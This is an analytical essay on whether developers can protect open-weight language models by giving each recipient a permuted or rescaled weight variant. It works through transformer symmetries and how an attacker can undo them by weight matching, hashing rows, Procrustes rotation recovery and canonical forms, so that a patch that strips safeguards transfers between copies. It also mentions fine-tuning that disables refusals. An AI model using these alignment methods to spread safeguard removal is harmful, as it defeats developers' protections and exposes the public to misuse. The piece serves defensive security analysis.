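# Permuted and Rescaled Copies of Open-Weight Models, and Whether Weight Matching Undoes Them

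## Why a developer might give each recipient different weights

Two files of neural-network weights can differ in nearly every position and still produce the same output for every input. A change to the weights that leaves every output the same is called a symmetry. A developer who publishes a model could use symmetries to give each recipient a copy with different weights, called a variant. This could help protect the model's safeguards, because if somebody works out how to strip them from one variant, the result may not work on the others. How much protection variants give depends mostly on how easily an attacker can undo the change.

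### Weights, fine-tuning and open release

A neural network computes its output in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative sums with zero. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. A large language model has billions of weights, stored as matrices whose rows and columns correspond to units. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the error on examples.

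Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples to change how the model behaves. Developers fine-tune a model so that it refuses dangerous requests, and other people can fine-tune it again to remove the refusals. Training a low-rank adapter is a form of fine-tuning that takes fewer resources. It leaves the original weight matrix unchanged and trains two thin matrices, whose product the user adds to the original. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers, but a rank-8 adapter for it contains only 65,536, so people can share adapters as small separate files.

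Model merging combines existing models by arithmetic on their weights. The simplest merge averages the weights at each position in two models. Another subtracts a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and adds the difference, called a task vector, to a third model. Adapters and merges both work only if the weight at a given position, such as row 7, column 12, has the same function in both files.

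The International AI Safety Report (2025) calls models open-weight if their weights are freely available for download. Such a release is permanent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o, which ran on the company's servers, after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and the paper concludes that defences can at best make harmful fine-tuning onerous. Giving each recipient different weights would be one attempt to make it more onerous.

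### The precedent in software security

The idea of protecting copies by making them differ comes from computer security. Millions of machines run identical copies of a program, so an attacker can download one, study it and build an exploit that works on all of them. Larsen, Homescu and colleagues (2014), in *SoK*, a survey of automated software diversity, describe this as an economy of scale for attackers. Randomizing details that do not affect what the program does, such as the order of independent instructions or the layout of the code, forces an attacker to deal with each system separately. Franz (2010), in *E unibus pluram*, proposed an app store whose compiler would build a unique version of a program for every download, and expected the versions to run at most about 5 per cent slower.

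Diversity is meant to prevent what work on copy protection calls "break once, break everywhere". Biddle, England and colleagues (2002), in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, assumed that some user would eventually defeat any protection system, and asked how far the damage would then spread. They classed a system as weak against "break once, break everywhere" if a break on one device works on all devices of its kind, and as strong if the knowledge gained from one device is useless on the next. DVD encryption was their example of a weak system, since the code that defeated it circulated on websites, in newsgroups and on T-shirts. Michael Rabin and Dennis Shasha use the more familiar phrase "break once, run everywhere" in *Preventing Piracy While Preserving Privacy* (2005), an article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's. The patent *Passive and active software objects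 containing bore resistant watermarking* describes one countermeasure. A publisher hides many identical marks in a program at secret locations and equips each customer's machine to check only one location, so a customer who extracts the secret learns about only one mark.

The software literature, however, deals with both attackers who have a copy of the program and attackers who break into a distant machine and usually cannot see the exact program running there. Larsen and colleagues state that diversity requires implementations to be private as well as different. A developer who publishes weights cannot meet that condition, because the recipient has all of them.

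The better comparison is with a customer who tampers with a program on their own computer, for example to remove a licence check. In *Run-Time Randomization to Mitigate Tampering*, Anckaert, Jakubowski and colleagues (2007) accept that a determined owner will eventually succeed. They argue that randomization limits how far the first success reaches but does not delay it. In *The Superdiversifier*, Jacob, Jakubowski and colleagues (2008) say that ideally an attacker would have to repeat the same effort on every copy.

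An attacker has to repeat the work by hand for each copy only if it can't be automated. Anckaert and colleagues describe a scheme in which a program contains several disguised versions of the same check. A tamperer who finds one still has to look for the others by hand, because no general algorithm can recognise every equivalent piece of code. Undoing a reordering of weights is much easier to automate. Weight matching pairs the units of two copies by the similarity of their weights, and for a single layer a standard algorithm finds the best pairing in polynomial time. Software diversity has faced a comparable problem from what Larsen and colleagues call just-in-time code reuse, an attack that reads the target's code while it runs and assembles an exploit to suit it.

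Software vendors also have a second defence that open-weight developers lack. *Proteus* (Anckaert, Jakubowski and Venkatesan) combines different copies for different users with updates tailored to each copy, so that a vendor can renew a protection after someone breaks it. An attacker with an open-weight model can keep the old file, because an update takes effect only where downstream developers choose to adopt it (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).

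### A network with three hidden units

A network's stored weights can change without changing its output. One example small enough to check by hand has two inputs, three hidden ReLU units, and one output. Swapping the first two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives the variant below.

| Position of hidden unit | Original: incoming weights | Original: outgoing weight | Variant: incoming weights | Variant: outgoing weight |
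|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 2 | 1, −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, −1 | 3 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | −1 | 2, 1 | −1 |

For the input (1, 2), the sums at the original's hidden units are 1×1 + 2×2 = 5, 1×1 − 1×2 = −1 and 2×1 + 1×2 = 4. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the output is 2×5 + 3×0 − 1×4 = 6. In the variant, the hidden values are 0, 5 and 4, and the output is 3×0 + 2×5 − 1×4 = 6. The two outputs match for every input because the swap changes only the order in which the network adds three terms.

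Suppose that a positive output triggers a refusal, and that an attacker who has studied the original wants to suppress it. The attacker writes a weight patch, a set of numbers to add to the weights, that subtracts 2 from the first outgoing weight. On the original, this cancels the first unit's contribution, so the output for (1, 2) drops from 6 to −4 and no longer triggers the refusal. On the variant, the same patch changes the outgoing weight of a different unit, whose value is 0 for this input, so the output stays at 6.

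For other inputs, the misplaced patch does unintended damage. With the input (3, 1), both unpatched networks give 9. The patch lowers the original's output to −1, as designed, and the variant's to 5. Anyone who knows about the swap can easily fix this by subtracting 2 from the second outgoing weight instead of the first. The variant then gives −4 and −1 for the two inputs, the same as the patched original.

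A swap of this kind is the simplest permutation, a reordering of units with the connected weights reordered to match. Rescaling a unit, for example by multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10, also leaves this network's output unchanged. Large language models have further symmetries of both types.

None of this requires training or data, since the developer only moves numbers around in a file. Ordinary programs are much harder to vary. Jacob and colleagues had a computer generate 8,308,224 candidate alternatives to a three-instruction routine that swaps two stored values. Of these, 2,426 did the same job, and most of those were longer and less efficient than the original. A layer of 100 hidden units has about 9 × 10^157 possible orderings, all equivalent and equally fast. That number alone does not protect against weight matching, because weight matching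 does not try the orderings one by one.

Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, measured how quickly real language models can be permuted and how much their output changes. Without a graphics processor, their method permuted the units and attention heads (parallel components inside a layer) of a 7-billion-parameter model in 3.5 seconds and of a 70-billion-parameter model in 37 seconds. Permutation loses no accuracy in exact arithmetic. Real models store 16-bit numbers, however, and rounding changed 0.2 per cent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the 7-billion-parameter model predicted, which is too few to affect its usefulness.

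Fernandez and colleagues aimed to trace leaks by using each customer's ordering of the weights as a hidden serial number. Telling copies apart is separate from preventing tampering, and a developer could achieve either without the other. Their work exposes a weakness in both uses, which is that a recipient who knows the method can reorder the weights again without harming the model. Researchers also use symmetries to make models more alike. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies them to pairs of large models so that their weights line up before a merge. Anyone who wants to realign the copies can therefore use the same operations that made them differ.

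### How tampering spreads from one copy to others

Suppose one recipient has removed the safeguards from their copy. The tampering can reach other people by three routes, and giving out variants affects each route differently.

The tamperer can publish a weight patch, either the full difference between the tampered and untampered weights or a small adapter, for others to add to their own copies. If all copies are identical, anyone can apply the patch as is. If the copies are variants, the patch changes the wrong units, as it did in the three-unit network, until someone rearranges it to fit.

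A tampering recipe is a procedure, such as fine-tuning on a given set of examples, that each person who receives it runs on their own copy of the model. The recipe doesn't refer to positions in the weight file, and training works out which weights to adjust in each copy, so there is no obvious reason why reordering the units would interfere. The effect of rescaling is less clear, because *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) found that it can speed up or slow down fine-tuning even though the model's output is the same at the start.

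Finally, the tamperer can pass on the tampered model. Tse and colleagues warn that a single act of malicious fine-tuning can give many users a compromised model this way. Those users run the tampered copy, so different weights in other people's copies don't affect them. Copy protection has the same gap. Biddle and colleagues explain that once one device has unlocked a film, the unlocked film circulates however well other devices resist.

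Variants can affect only the sharing of patches and recipes, because someone who passes on a whole tampered model doesn't need the tampering to work on another copy. Their use is therefore much narrower than the software precedent suggests. Someone who just wants a model without safeguards can download one of the thousands that already exist. Variants could matter to an attacker who needs the tampering to work on a particular other copy, such as one that a company has fine-tuned for its own products, or who wants to distribute a small adapter instead of a file of many gigabytes.

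The useful measure of protection is separation, the extra work needed to extend tampering from one copy to another. That work can include computing time, expertise, training data, or obtaining a reference model (a known network, such as the public base model, to align the variant with). A patch made for one copy works unchanged on identical copies, so any work needed to convert it for a variant counts as separation. But an attacker who also has the recipe for making the patch can rerun it on the variant instead of converting the patch. Against that attacker, the separation that variants add is at most the work required by the easier option.

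That ceiling may be low. According to Casper and colleagues, the best tamper-resistant safeguards have resisted only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when outside teams tested them, and even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They leave open whether attackers would be slowed by the difficulty of obtaining training data. If they would, a patch spares later attackers that expense, and preventing its reuse is worth more.

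Separation is also the standard for judging the evidence, which includes theorems, controlled experiments, attack studies and observations of public models. A patch or merge that fails on a variant is weak evidence if nobody has tried to align the two copies first. The evidence needs to show how much work the alignment takes and whether the tampering succeeds afterwards.

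## Changes to a transformer's weights that leave its output the same

Swapping two units in a three-unit network is a small example of a symmetry. Large language models have several kinds, which differ in how much a developer can change and how much an attacker has to undo. The oldest known kind is reordering hidden units. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) credits it to Robert Hecht-Nielsen, who described it in 1990.

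Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter Llama model), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which gives each token information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Each part takes a normalised copy of the vector as input and adds its output to the original vector. In formulas, x is a token's vector, capital letters are weight matrices, and an arrow means "is replaced by".

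### Feed-forward units

A plain feed-forward network computes W₂φ(W₁x), where φ is a function such as ReLU. Each row of W₁ holds one unit's incoming weights, and the matching column of W₂ holds its outgoing weights. A permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and 0 everywhere else, reorders the units:

W₁ → PW₁, W₂ → W₂Pᵀ

Because φ acts on each number separately, φ(PW₁x) = Pφ(W₁x). The transpose Pᵀ undoes P, so W₂PᵀPφ(W₁x) = W₂φ(W₁x). *DeepWeightFlow* (Gupta, Biggs and colleagues, 2026) gives essentially the same proof for networks that add a constant, called a bias, to each unit's sum. In those networks, each bias has to be permuted along with its unit.

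Llama and many later models use gated units instead. A gate matrix G and an up matrix U both read the input, the network multiplies their results number by number (written ⊙), and a down matrix D produces the output:

D(φ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

Here the developer has to permute the rows of G and U in the same way, because each gate value multiplies the up value at the same index. With G → PG, U → PU and D → DPᵀ, the network computes the same products in a different order, and DPᵀ sums them with the same weights as before.

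The activation function φ determines whether the developer can also rescale a unit. Kim (2026) classifies the common cases for transformers in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, and Zhao and colleagues cover tanh, an S-shaped function that older networks used.

| Function | Factors that leave the output unchanged | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Any positive factor on the incoming weights, with the outgoing weights divided by it | ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) when c is positive |
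| tanh | Only −1, on both sides | tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) |
| GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU | None | GELU(2) is about 1.95, but twice GELU(1) is about 1.68 |
| SwiGLU, the gated unit in Llama | Any factor except 0 on the up weights, with the down weights divided by it; none on the gate weights | The unit's output is proportional to its up value |

Reordering and rescaling leave each unit separate. Mixing units generally changes the output, because the function φ is applied between the two matrices. Suppose a developer replaces two ReLU units with one that takes the sum of their inputs and one that takes the difference. When the original inputs are −1 and 1, the original units output 0 and 1. The mixed units receive 0 and −2, which ReLU turns into two zeros, and no later matrix can recover 0 and 1 from those.

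The symmetries of a feed-forward layer are therefore mostly discrete and come from reordering its units. The only continuous freedom is a separate scale for each unit, where φ permits it. The same limit applies to *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method that uses symmetries to make models easier to compress. A rotation just before the down matrix cancels mathematically, but the developer cannot fold all of it into the stored weights.

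### Attention heads

Each head in an attention layer scores each available token y against the current token x by taking the dot product of a query Qx and a key Ky. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head averages the tokens' values Vy using those weights, and an output matrix O converts the average back into a vector of the original length.

The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order makes no difference. For any reordering π, the developer can replace the four matrices of head i with those of head π(i):

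(Qᵢ, Kᵢ, Vᵢ, Oᵢ) → (Q_π(i), K_π(i), V_π(i), O_π(i))

Attention also has a much larger symmetry inside each head. In the basic design, with no position information between query and key, the score is xᵀQᵀKy. For any invertible matrix M, the developer can make the change

Q → MQ, K → M⁻ᵀK

where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of M's inverse. The new score contains QᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀK, and the two middle matrices cancel to leave QᵀK. A second invertible matrix N fits between value and output:

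V → NV, O → ON⁻¹

The attention weights are single numbers, so N passes straight through the averaging and cancels against N⁻¹ in the output matrix.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Model Unmerging* why attention permits this and feed-forward layers do not. Attention applies no function to the individual numbers between query and key, or between value and output. Softmax acts only on the score that the query and key produce, which M does not change. The developer can therefore mix a head's internal dimensions in any proportion, so the symmetry is continuous. In a head with 128 internal dimensions, M and N each contain 16,384 numbers that can be chosen freely as long as the matrices stay invertible. Wang and colleagues use such matrices to defend models against merging.

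*Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) restricts M and N to rotations, which preserve the length of every vector. Rotations allow fewer changes to the weights than general invertible matrices do, but they do not magnify rounding errors.

No matter how much M and N change the stored matrices, the products QᵀK and OV stay the same. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, treats these products as the real content of a head and the separate matrices as one way of writing it down. This seriously limits a developer who wants to hide something, because anyone with the file can multiply the matrices and get the same products from every copy, apart from the order of the heads and any change to the embedding dimension.

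### Restrictions in newer attention designs

Llama and many other current models use rotary position embeddings, which rule out most choices of the matrix M between query and key. The method splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle that grows with the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score becomes xᵀQᵀTKy, where T is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. M then cancels only if MᵀT = TMᵀ for every distance.

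Two rotations of the same pair give the same result in either order, and so do a rotation and a uniform scaling. M can therefore rotate and scale each pair, but it cannot mix pairs, because they turn at different rates and mixing them would change the score at some distance. *WUSH-KV* (2026), a method for compressing the keys and values that a model keeps in memory, sets out this condition. A head with 128 internal dimensions has 64 pairs, each with one angle and one scaling factor, so M has 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. The developer cannot even reorder the query and key dimensions inside a head. The value and output weights are not restricted in this way, because rotary embeddings do not apply to them.

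*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two rotary attention layers compute the same function, one can always be turned into the other by reordering the heads, rotating and scaling each query–key pair, and inserting an invertible matrix between value and output. The theorem requires that the matrices have full rank and that no two heads compare tokens in the same way, conditions that almost all weight settings meet. An attacker who can undo these three operations therefore has nothing further to undo inside the layer. Older models that add fixed position vectors to the embeddings still allow the whole range of M.

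Grouped-query attention restricts these changes further because several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. The same M must serve every query head in the group, and the same N all their output matrices. In *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) proved that one pair of invertible matrices per group accounts for every small change that preserves the layer's function. Their formula omits rotary embeddings, which would restrict M to pairs of dimensions, as before. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) applies the same constraint when aligning two models, fitting a single query–key scale for each group.

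Grouping query heads also reduces the number of possible head orderings. Thirty-two independent heads have 32! orderings, and specifying one takes about 118 bits. If the 32 query heads form eight groups of four, the developer can reorder whole groups, and query heads within a group, but cannot move a head from one group to another. Specifying an ordering then takes about 52 bits.

Some models, including Qwen3, also normalise queries and keys. In the version that *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) describes, each head divides its query by the root mean square of the query's entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain, and it does the same to its key. A matrix M would have to pass through the division and the gains as well as the rotary rotation. *WUSH-KV* shows that, with fixed gains that follow no special pattern, M can only flip the signs of whole pairs, leaving 64 yes-or-no choices in a head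 with 128 dimensions.

Because the division removes the query's overall size, a developer can still multiply a head's query matrix by any positive factor without changing the key matrix. The developer can also divide the query gains and multiply the key gains by the same factors, as long as both numbers in a rotary pair get the same factor. Common implementations share the gains across heads, so these factors must be the same for every head in a layer.

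### Normalisation and the embedding dimension

Llama normalises each token's vector with RMSNorm before every attention and feed-forward part:

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / rms(x)

Here rms(x) is the root mean square of the entries of x, and g is a list of learned gains. The developer can multiply gain gⱼ by any nonzero factor aⱼ and divide column j of the next matrix by aⱼ, and the two changes cancel. The developer must do this division in every matrix that takes the normalised vector as input, which means Q, K and V in the attention part and G and U in the feed-forward part. Choosing aⱼ = 1/gⱼ turns all the gains into 1 and moves their effect into the matrices.

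The largest change reorders the embedding dimension, the 4,096 positions in the token vector. According to Fernandez and colleagues, who built their watermark from these symmetries, the developer must reorder every token's embedding vector and all the gains with the same permutation P. The developer must also change matrices that read from the vector (Q, K, V, G, U and the final output matrix) from W to WPᵀ, and matrices that write to it (O and D) from W to PW.

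If all gains equal 1, a rotation R can replace P. R preserves the length of x, so RMSNorm(Rx) = R·RMSNorm(x). A reading matrix WRᵀ applied to this rotated input gives the same output as W applied to the original input. A writing matrix RW gives a rotated output, which the network adds to an already rotated vector, so the sum is the original sum rotated by R. The rotation carries through every layer until Rᵀ removes it at the output matrix.

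*ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, points out that all layers must use the same R because each adds its result to the same running vector. The developer therefore chooses R once for the whole network, whereas each feed-forward layer can have its own ordering. An attacker who works out R in one part of the network also knows it for the rest.

Rotation usually changes a transformer's output if the model uses a normalisation method other than RMSNorm. *KroQuant* (2026) tested six common methods with a random rotation in 64 dimensions. RMSNorm gave the same answer to within floating-point precision, and the other five, including the LayerNorm of older transformers, had errors of order 1. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the entries, which a random rotation changes. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) shows that LayerNorm still allows rotations that leave the vector of all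 ones in place, because these don't change the average. Reordering the entries works with both LayerNorm and RMSNorm, because neither an average nor a root mean square depends on their order.

Zhao and colleagues describe another symmetry, which applies to any matrix followed by softmax. In a language model, adding the same vector to every row of the final output matrix changes every next-token score by the same amount. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the predicted probabilities stay the same.

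### Whether there are others

The theorem by Tran and colleagues leaves little room for a developer to find a symmetry in attention layers that attackers don't know about. In feed-forward layers, the possible symmetries depend on the activation function. According to Zhao and colleagues, reordering and sign flips are the only symmetries of tanh networks under known conditions, but ReLU networks can have hidden ones. For example, a ReLU unit that no input ever switches on outputs 0 whatever its exact weights are. Symmetries of this kind offer little protection, because they only change weights that have no effect on the output.

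The full set of symmetries of a complete transformer is not known. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) listed the known symmetries of a standard transformer block and stated that the list was incomplete, and Tran and colleagues know of no full account that covers several layers together. Nguyen and Montúfar proved that a network has all the continuous symmetries of its parts, and that it has no others if the function of the whole network determines the function of each part. Transformers with RMSNorm don't meet that condition, because rotating the embedding dimension changes what every layer computes but leaves the final output the same.

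### Counting the variants of a 7-billion-parameter model

Each feed-forward layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 11,008 units, which can be arranged in 11,008! different orders. Specifying one of these orders takes about 132,000 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 11,008!). The model has 32 layers that can be reordered independently, so specifying an order for all of them takes about 4.2 million bits. The number of possible variants has about 1.27 million digits, while 33 bits are enough to give every living person a different copy.

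The other reorderings add little to this. Reordering the 32 heads in each layer contributes about 3,800 bits over the whole model, and reordering the embedding dimension contributes about 43,000. Continuous symmetries can't be counted this way, but their number of free parameters gives an idea of their size. The matrices between value and output have about 16.8 million free parameters across the model's 1,024 heads.

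Like the count for a layer of 100 units, these figures measure how many arrangements are possible, not how hard the change is to undo. A shuffled pack of cards has 52! possible orders, about 226 bits, but anybody can sort it within a few minutes because each card is marked with its rank and suit. Feed-forward units can be identified in a similar way, because each has 12,288 weights (4,096 each in the gate, up and down matrices) that stay the same when the unit moves to another position. Rescaling or rotating the weights makes a unit harder to recognise at a glance, but the developer then depends on the attacker not knowing how to reverse those operations.

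### Rounding, extreme scales and quantization

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but rounding affects the other symmetries about as little as it affects reordering. Fernandez and colleagues tested them one at a time on the 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Rotating the query–key pairs changed 0.18 per cent of the predicted tokens, and scaling the gains by factors between 0.1 and 10 changed 0.24 per cent. Combining both with reordering changed 1.77 per cent, which is still small but matters to a developer who promises identical copies. Rescaling by powers of two avoids rounding error, provided the result stays within the format's range, because it changes only the exponent of a floating-point number.

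Normalisation introduces a further small error. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so normalising a query does not exactly cancel a factor applied to the matrix that produces it. Kim therefore leaves such near-symmetries out of the main experiments in *Same Function, Different Gradients*.

Extreme factors can destroy weights. In one common 16-bit format, the largest number is 65,504, and a weight of 0.02 divided by a million rounds to zero. Nearly non-invertible matrices cause similar trouble, because they or their inverses magnify small errors. Large factors are also easy to spot. Kim found that in eight public models, factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to give the paired attention matrices equal overall size. A query matrix a thousand times larger than its key matrix would therefore stand out, and an attacker could rebalance the two.

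Quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory, is the most important practical limit on these changes. Many quantization formats use one scale for a block of neighbouring weights, so even reordering the weights can change which ones share a scale and how each is rounded. Mixing dimensions can have a much greater effect. *WUSH-KV* tested several transformations of the stored keys and values of Qwen3-8B, all of which cancel out at full precision. It measured perplexity, a score for next-token prediction where lower is better. The uncompressed model scored 9.72. Across the transformations, scores ranged from 9.73 to 11.36 with keys and values at four bits, and from 10.51 to 258.29 at two bits.

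Those tests compressed the model's working memory, not its weights, but rounding causes the difference in both cases. Recipients who quantize their variants could end up with models of noticeably different quality. Some would also unintentionally remove part of the developer's change because, as Kim notes, certain quantization tools start by evening out the scales of adjacent layers.

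## Theory: recovering the hidden change by matching weights

Anyone who wants to transfer tampering from one copy to another has to work out which permutation and rescaling turns the first copy into the second. The developer keeps it secret, but weight matching can often recover it from the two files alone.

### Matching the units of one layer

Suppose an attacker has a reference model and a variant in which the developer reordered the hidden units of one layer. The attacker writes the reference layer as a table A with one row per unit, listing the unit's incoming and outgoing weights, and writes the variant's layer as a table B in the same way. The aim is to find the permutation S of B's rows that brings B as close as possible to A. The squared distance between them expands to

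‖A − SB‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖SB‖² − 2⟨A, SB⟩

Here ‖A‖² is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in A. The inner product ⟨A, SB⟩ is the sum of the products of the numbers at matching positions in A and SB. Reordering rows does not change a sum of squares, so the first two terms are the same for every S. The permutation with the smallest distance is therefore the one with the largest inner product.

If S moves row π(i) of B to position i, the inner product is

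a₁·b_π(1) + a₂·b_π(2) + … + aₙ·b_π(n)

Each term depends on a single pair of units, so the attacker can fill in an n-by-n table of scores once, then pick one score from each row and each column to make the total as large as possible. As Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) point out in *Git Re-Basin*, this is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly.

The network with three hidden units is small enough to match by hand. Its rows, with the two incoming weights first, are (1, 2, 2), (1, −1, 3) and (2, 1, −1), and the variant has the first two swapped. The scores are:

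| | Variant unit 1 | Variant unit 2 | Variant unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original unit 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Original unit 2 | 11 | 5 | −2 |
| Original unit 3 | −2 | 2 | 6 |

There are six ways to pair the units. Leaving them in order gives 5 + 5 + 6 = 16. Pairing original unit 1 with variant unit 2, and original unit 2 with variant unit 1, gives 9 + 11 + 6 = 26. The other four pairings give 15 or 5, so the swap has the highest total. The squared entries in each table also add up to 26, so the squared distance after the swap is 26 + 26 − 2×26 = 0, and the attacker knows that the match is perfect.

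The standard method for larger layers is the Hungarian algorithm. Its running time grows at most with the cube of the number of units, which is about 1.3 trillion steps for one feed-forward layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Computing the scores for that layer takes about 1.5 trillion multiplications, because each unit has 12,288 weights. Computing them for all 32 layers takes about as much arithmetic as the model uses to process 7,000 tokens of text.

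*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) uses a shortcut that needs less computation. It takes the largest entry in each row and checks whether these entries are all in different columns. In the example above, they are 9, 11 and 6, all in different columns, so the shortcut gives the right answer.

### Why several layers can be harder

In an ordinary network, the units of one layer feed directly into the next. If the developer reorders both layers, the matrix between them changes from W to PWQᵀ, with one unknown permutation on its rows and another on its columns. The score for pairing two units in the second layer depends on how the attacker paired the units in the first, because the first pairing determines which columns to compare.

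Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best match over all layers is NP-hard once a network has three or more weight matrices. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. Their proof starts from the quadratic assignment problem, which is known to be hard and in which a single permutation reorders both the rows and the columns of a matrix. They add a large number to the diagonal of one matrix and subtract it from the diagonal of the other, which forces the two unknown permutations to be equal. A fast method for matching networks would therefore also solve the quadratic assignment problem.

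Ainsworth and colleagues therefore use an approximate algorithm for separately trained networks. It fixes the ordering of every layer except one, solves the linear assignment problem for that layer, and repeats this with other layers until nothing changes. The algorithm always stops, because no step lowers the total similarity and the number of orderings is finite, but it may not find the best ordering.

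This hardness offers a developer of variants almost no protection. It applies to the worst cases among arbitrary pairs of networks, whereas two copies of one model have an ordering that matches them perfectly. If the developer has only reordered the weights, their values are unchanged, so an attacker can compute a hash (a short fingerprint) of each row in the reference model and look up the variant's rows. If the developer has also shuffled the embedding dimension, the numbers within each row are in a different order, so the attacker sorts them before computing the hash. Two units with the same sorted list of 4,096 weights are almost certainly the same unit. The attacker needs only one pass through the file and some sorting, and doesn't have to solve an assignment problem.

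Another way to avoid the hardness is to match units by their activations, as Ainsworth and colleagues also do. Activations are the values that units output, so this method needs a little text to run through both networks. Each layer then becomes a separate assignment problem. In an exact copy, a unit's activation is the same as in the original, or a fixed multiple of it if the developer rescaled the unit. Nothing the developer does to the embedding dimension affects these values.

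Noise makes hashing useless, because changing one digit changes the hash. The hard case would be a single noisy matrix whose rows and columns the developer has shuffled with the same secret permutation. In *Sharp threshold for alignment of graph databases with Gaussian weights*, Ganassali (2020) proved exactly how similar two such random matrices must be for recovery to be possible with unlimited computing power. Researchers conjecture that there is a wide range of similarity in which recovery is possible in principle but no efficient algorithm can do it. A developer would like the attacker's problem to fall in that range, but the token vocabulary of a language model prevents this.

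### Tokens as fixed points

A language model's embedding matrix E has one row for each token and one column for each embedding dimension. In the Llama model, it has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns. The developer can scramble the columns but cannot hide which row belongs to which token, because recipients need the tokenizer, the file that assigns a number to every token, to use the model. The attacker therefore knows which token each row represents and only needs to find how the developer changed the columns.

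If the developer shuffled the embedding dimension, each column is a list of 32,000 numbers, and the attacker can pair the columns of the two files as if they were units. If the developer applied a rotation R, the new embedding matrix is E′ = ERᵀ. Finding the rotation that brings E closest to E′ is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Its solution comes from a single product:

E′ᵀE = R(EᵀE)

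The matrix EᵀE is symmetric, and its eigenvalues are all positive if E has full rank. Every invertible matrix factors uniquely into a rotation (or reflection) and a matrix of this kind. Software can compute this factorization, called the polar decomposition, directly, and applying it to E′ᵀE gives R. Zhang and Goldstein note that this requires at least as many tokens as embedding dimensions, which language models easily satisfy. Their method then checks whether R is close to a permutation, and finishes with the embeddings before moving on to the other matrices.

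That order of work suits the structure of a transformer. All layers share the same R, so one calculation is enough to remove it from the whole model:

1. The attacker multiplies the normalisation gains into the matrices that follow them, in both copies, so that all gains become 1.
2. The embedding matrices give R. The attacker multiplies every matrix that reads from the embedding dimension by R on the right, and every matrix that writes to it by Rᵀ on the left.
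3. The feed-forward layers are now independent of each other, because they connect only through the embedding dimension. Each one is a single linear assignment problem.
4. In the attention layers, the products OV identify the heads. Least squares then finds the matrix N that turns the reference head's V into the variant's, and a similar fit finds the angles and scales between query and key.

Matching all 32 layers jointly thus becomes 32 separate matching problems, plus some linear algebra. Zhang and Goldstein caution that their numerical methods might still miss certain combinations of transformations.

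Step 4 can go wrong if the attacker gives the fit too much freedom. In *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use least squares to undo secret changes to the attention matrices of a fine-tuned model, with the public base model as reference. They prove that the error in the recovered matrix is never larger than τ, the change that fine-tuning made. This guarantee is limited, because it allows an error as large as the whole difference between the fine-tuned model and the public one.

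The paper's formula chooses the matrix that brings the variant closest to the base, so it also undoes part of τ. For a square matrix of full rank, it undoes all of τ and returns the base weights. For a single head, with a 128 × 4,096 value matrix, it would remove only about 3 per cent of the squared size of a τ that pointed in a random direction. An attacker who fits one small matrix per head, as the symmetry allows, therefore keeps nearly all of the fine-tuning.

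### Canonical forms

Attackers who have no reference model can instead use a canonical form, a rule that picks one representative from each set of equivalent networks, so that any two variants turn into the same file. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) describes a simple rule for ordinary networks, which scales each unit's weights to a standard length and orders the units by their first weight.

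Suppose the developer multiplies the incoming weights (1, −1) of the second unit in the small example by 10 and divides its outgoing weight of 3 by 10. The variant then contains (10, −10) and 0.3. Scaling the incoming weights to length 1 gives (0.71, −0.71) in both the original and the variant, and the outgoing weight becomes 4.24 in both. The three units then have first weights of 0.45, 0.71 and 0.89, and sorting by these puts the units in the same order however the developer reordered or rescaled them. The scaling has to come before the sorting, because otherwise the factor of 10 would move the unit to a different place in the order.

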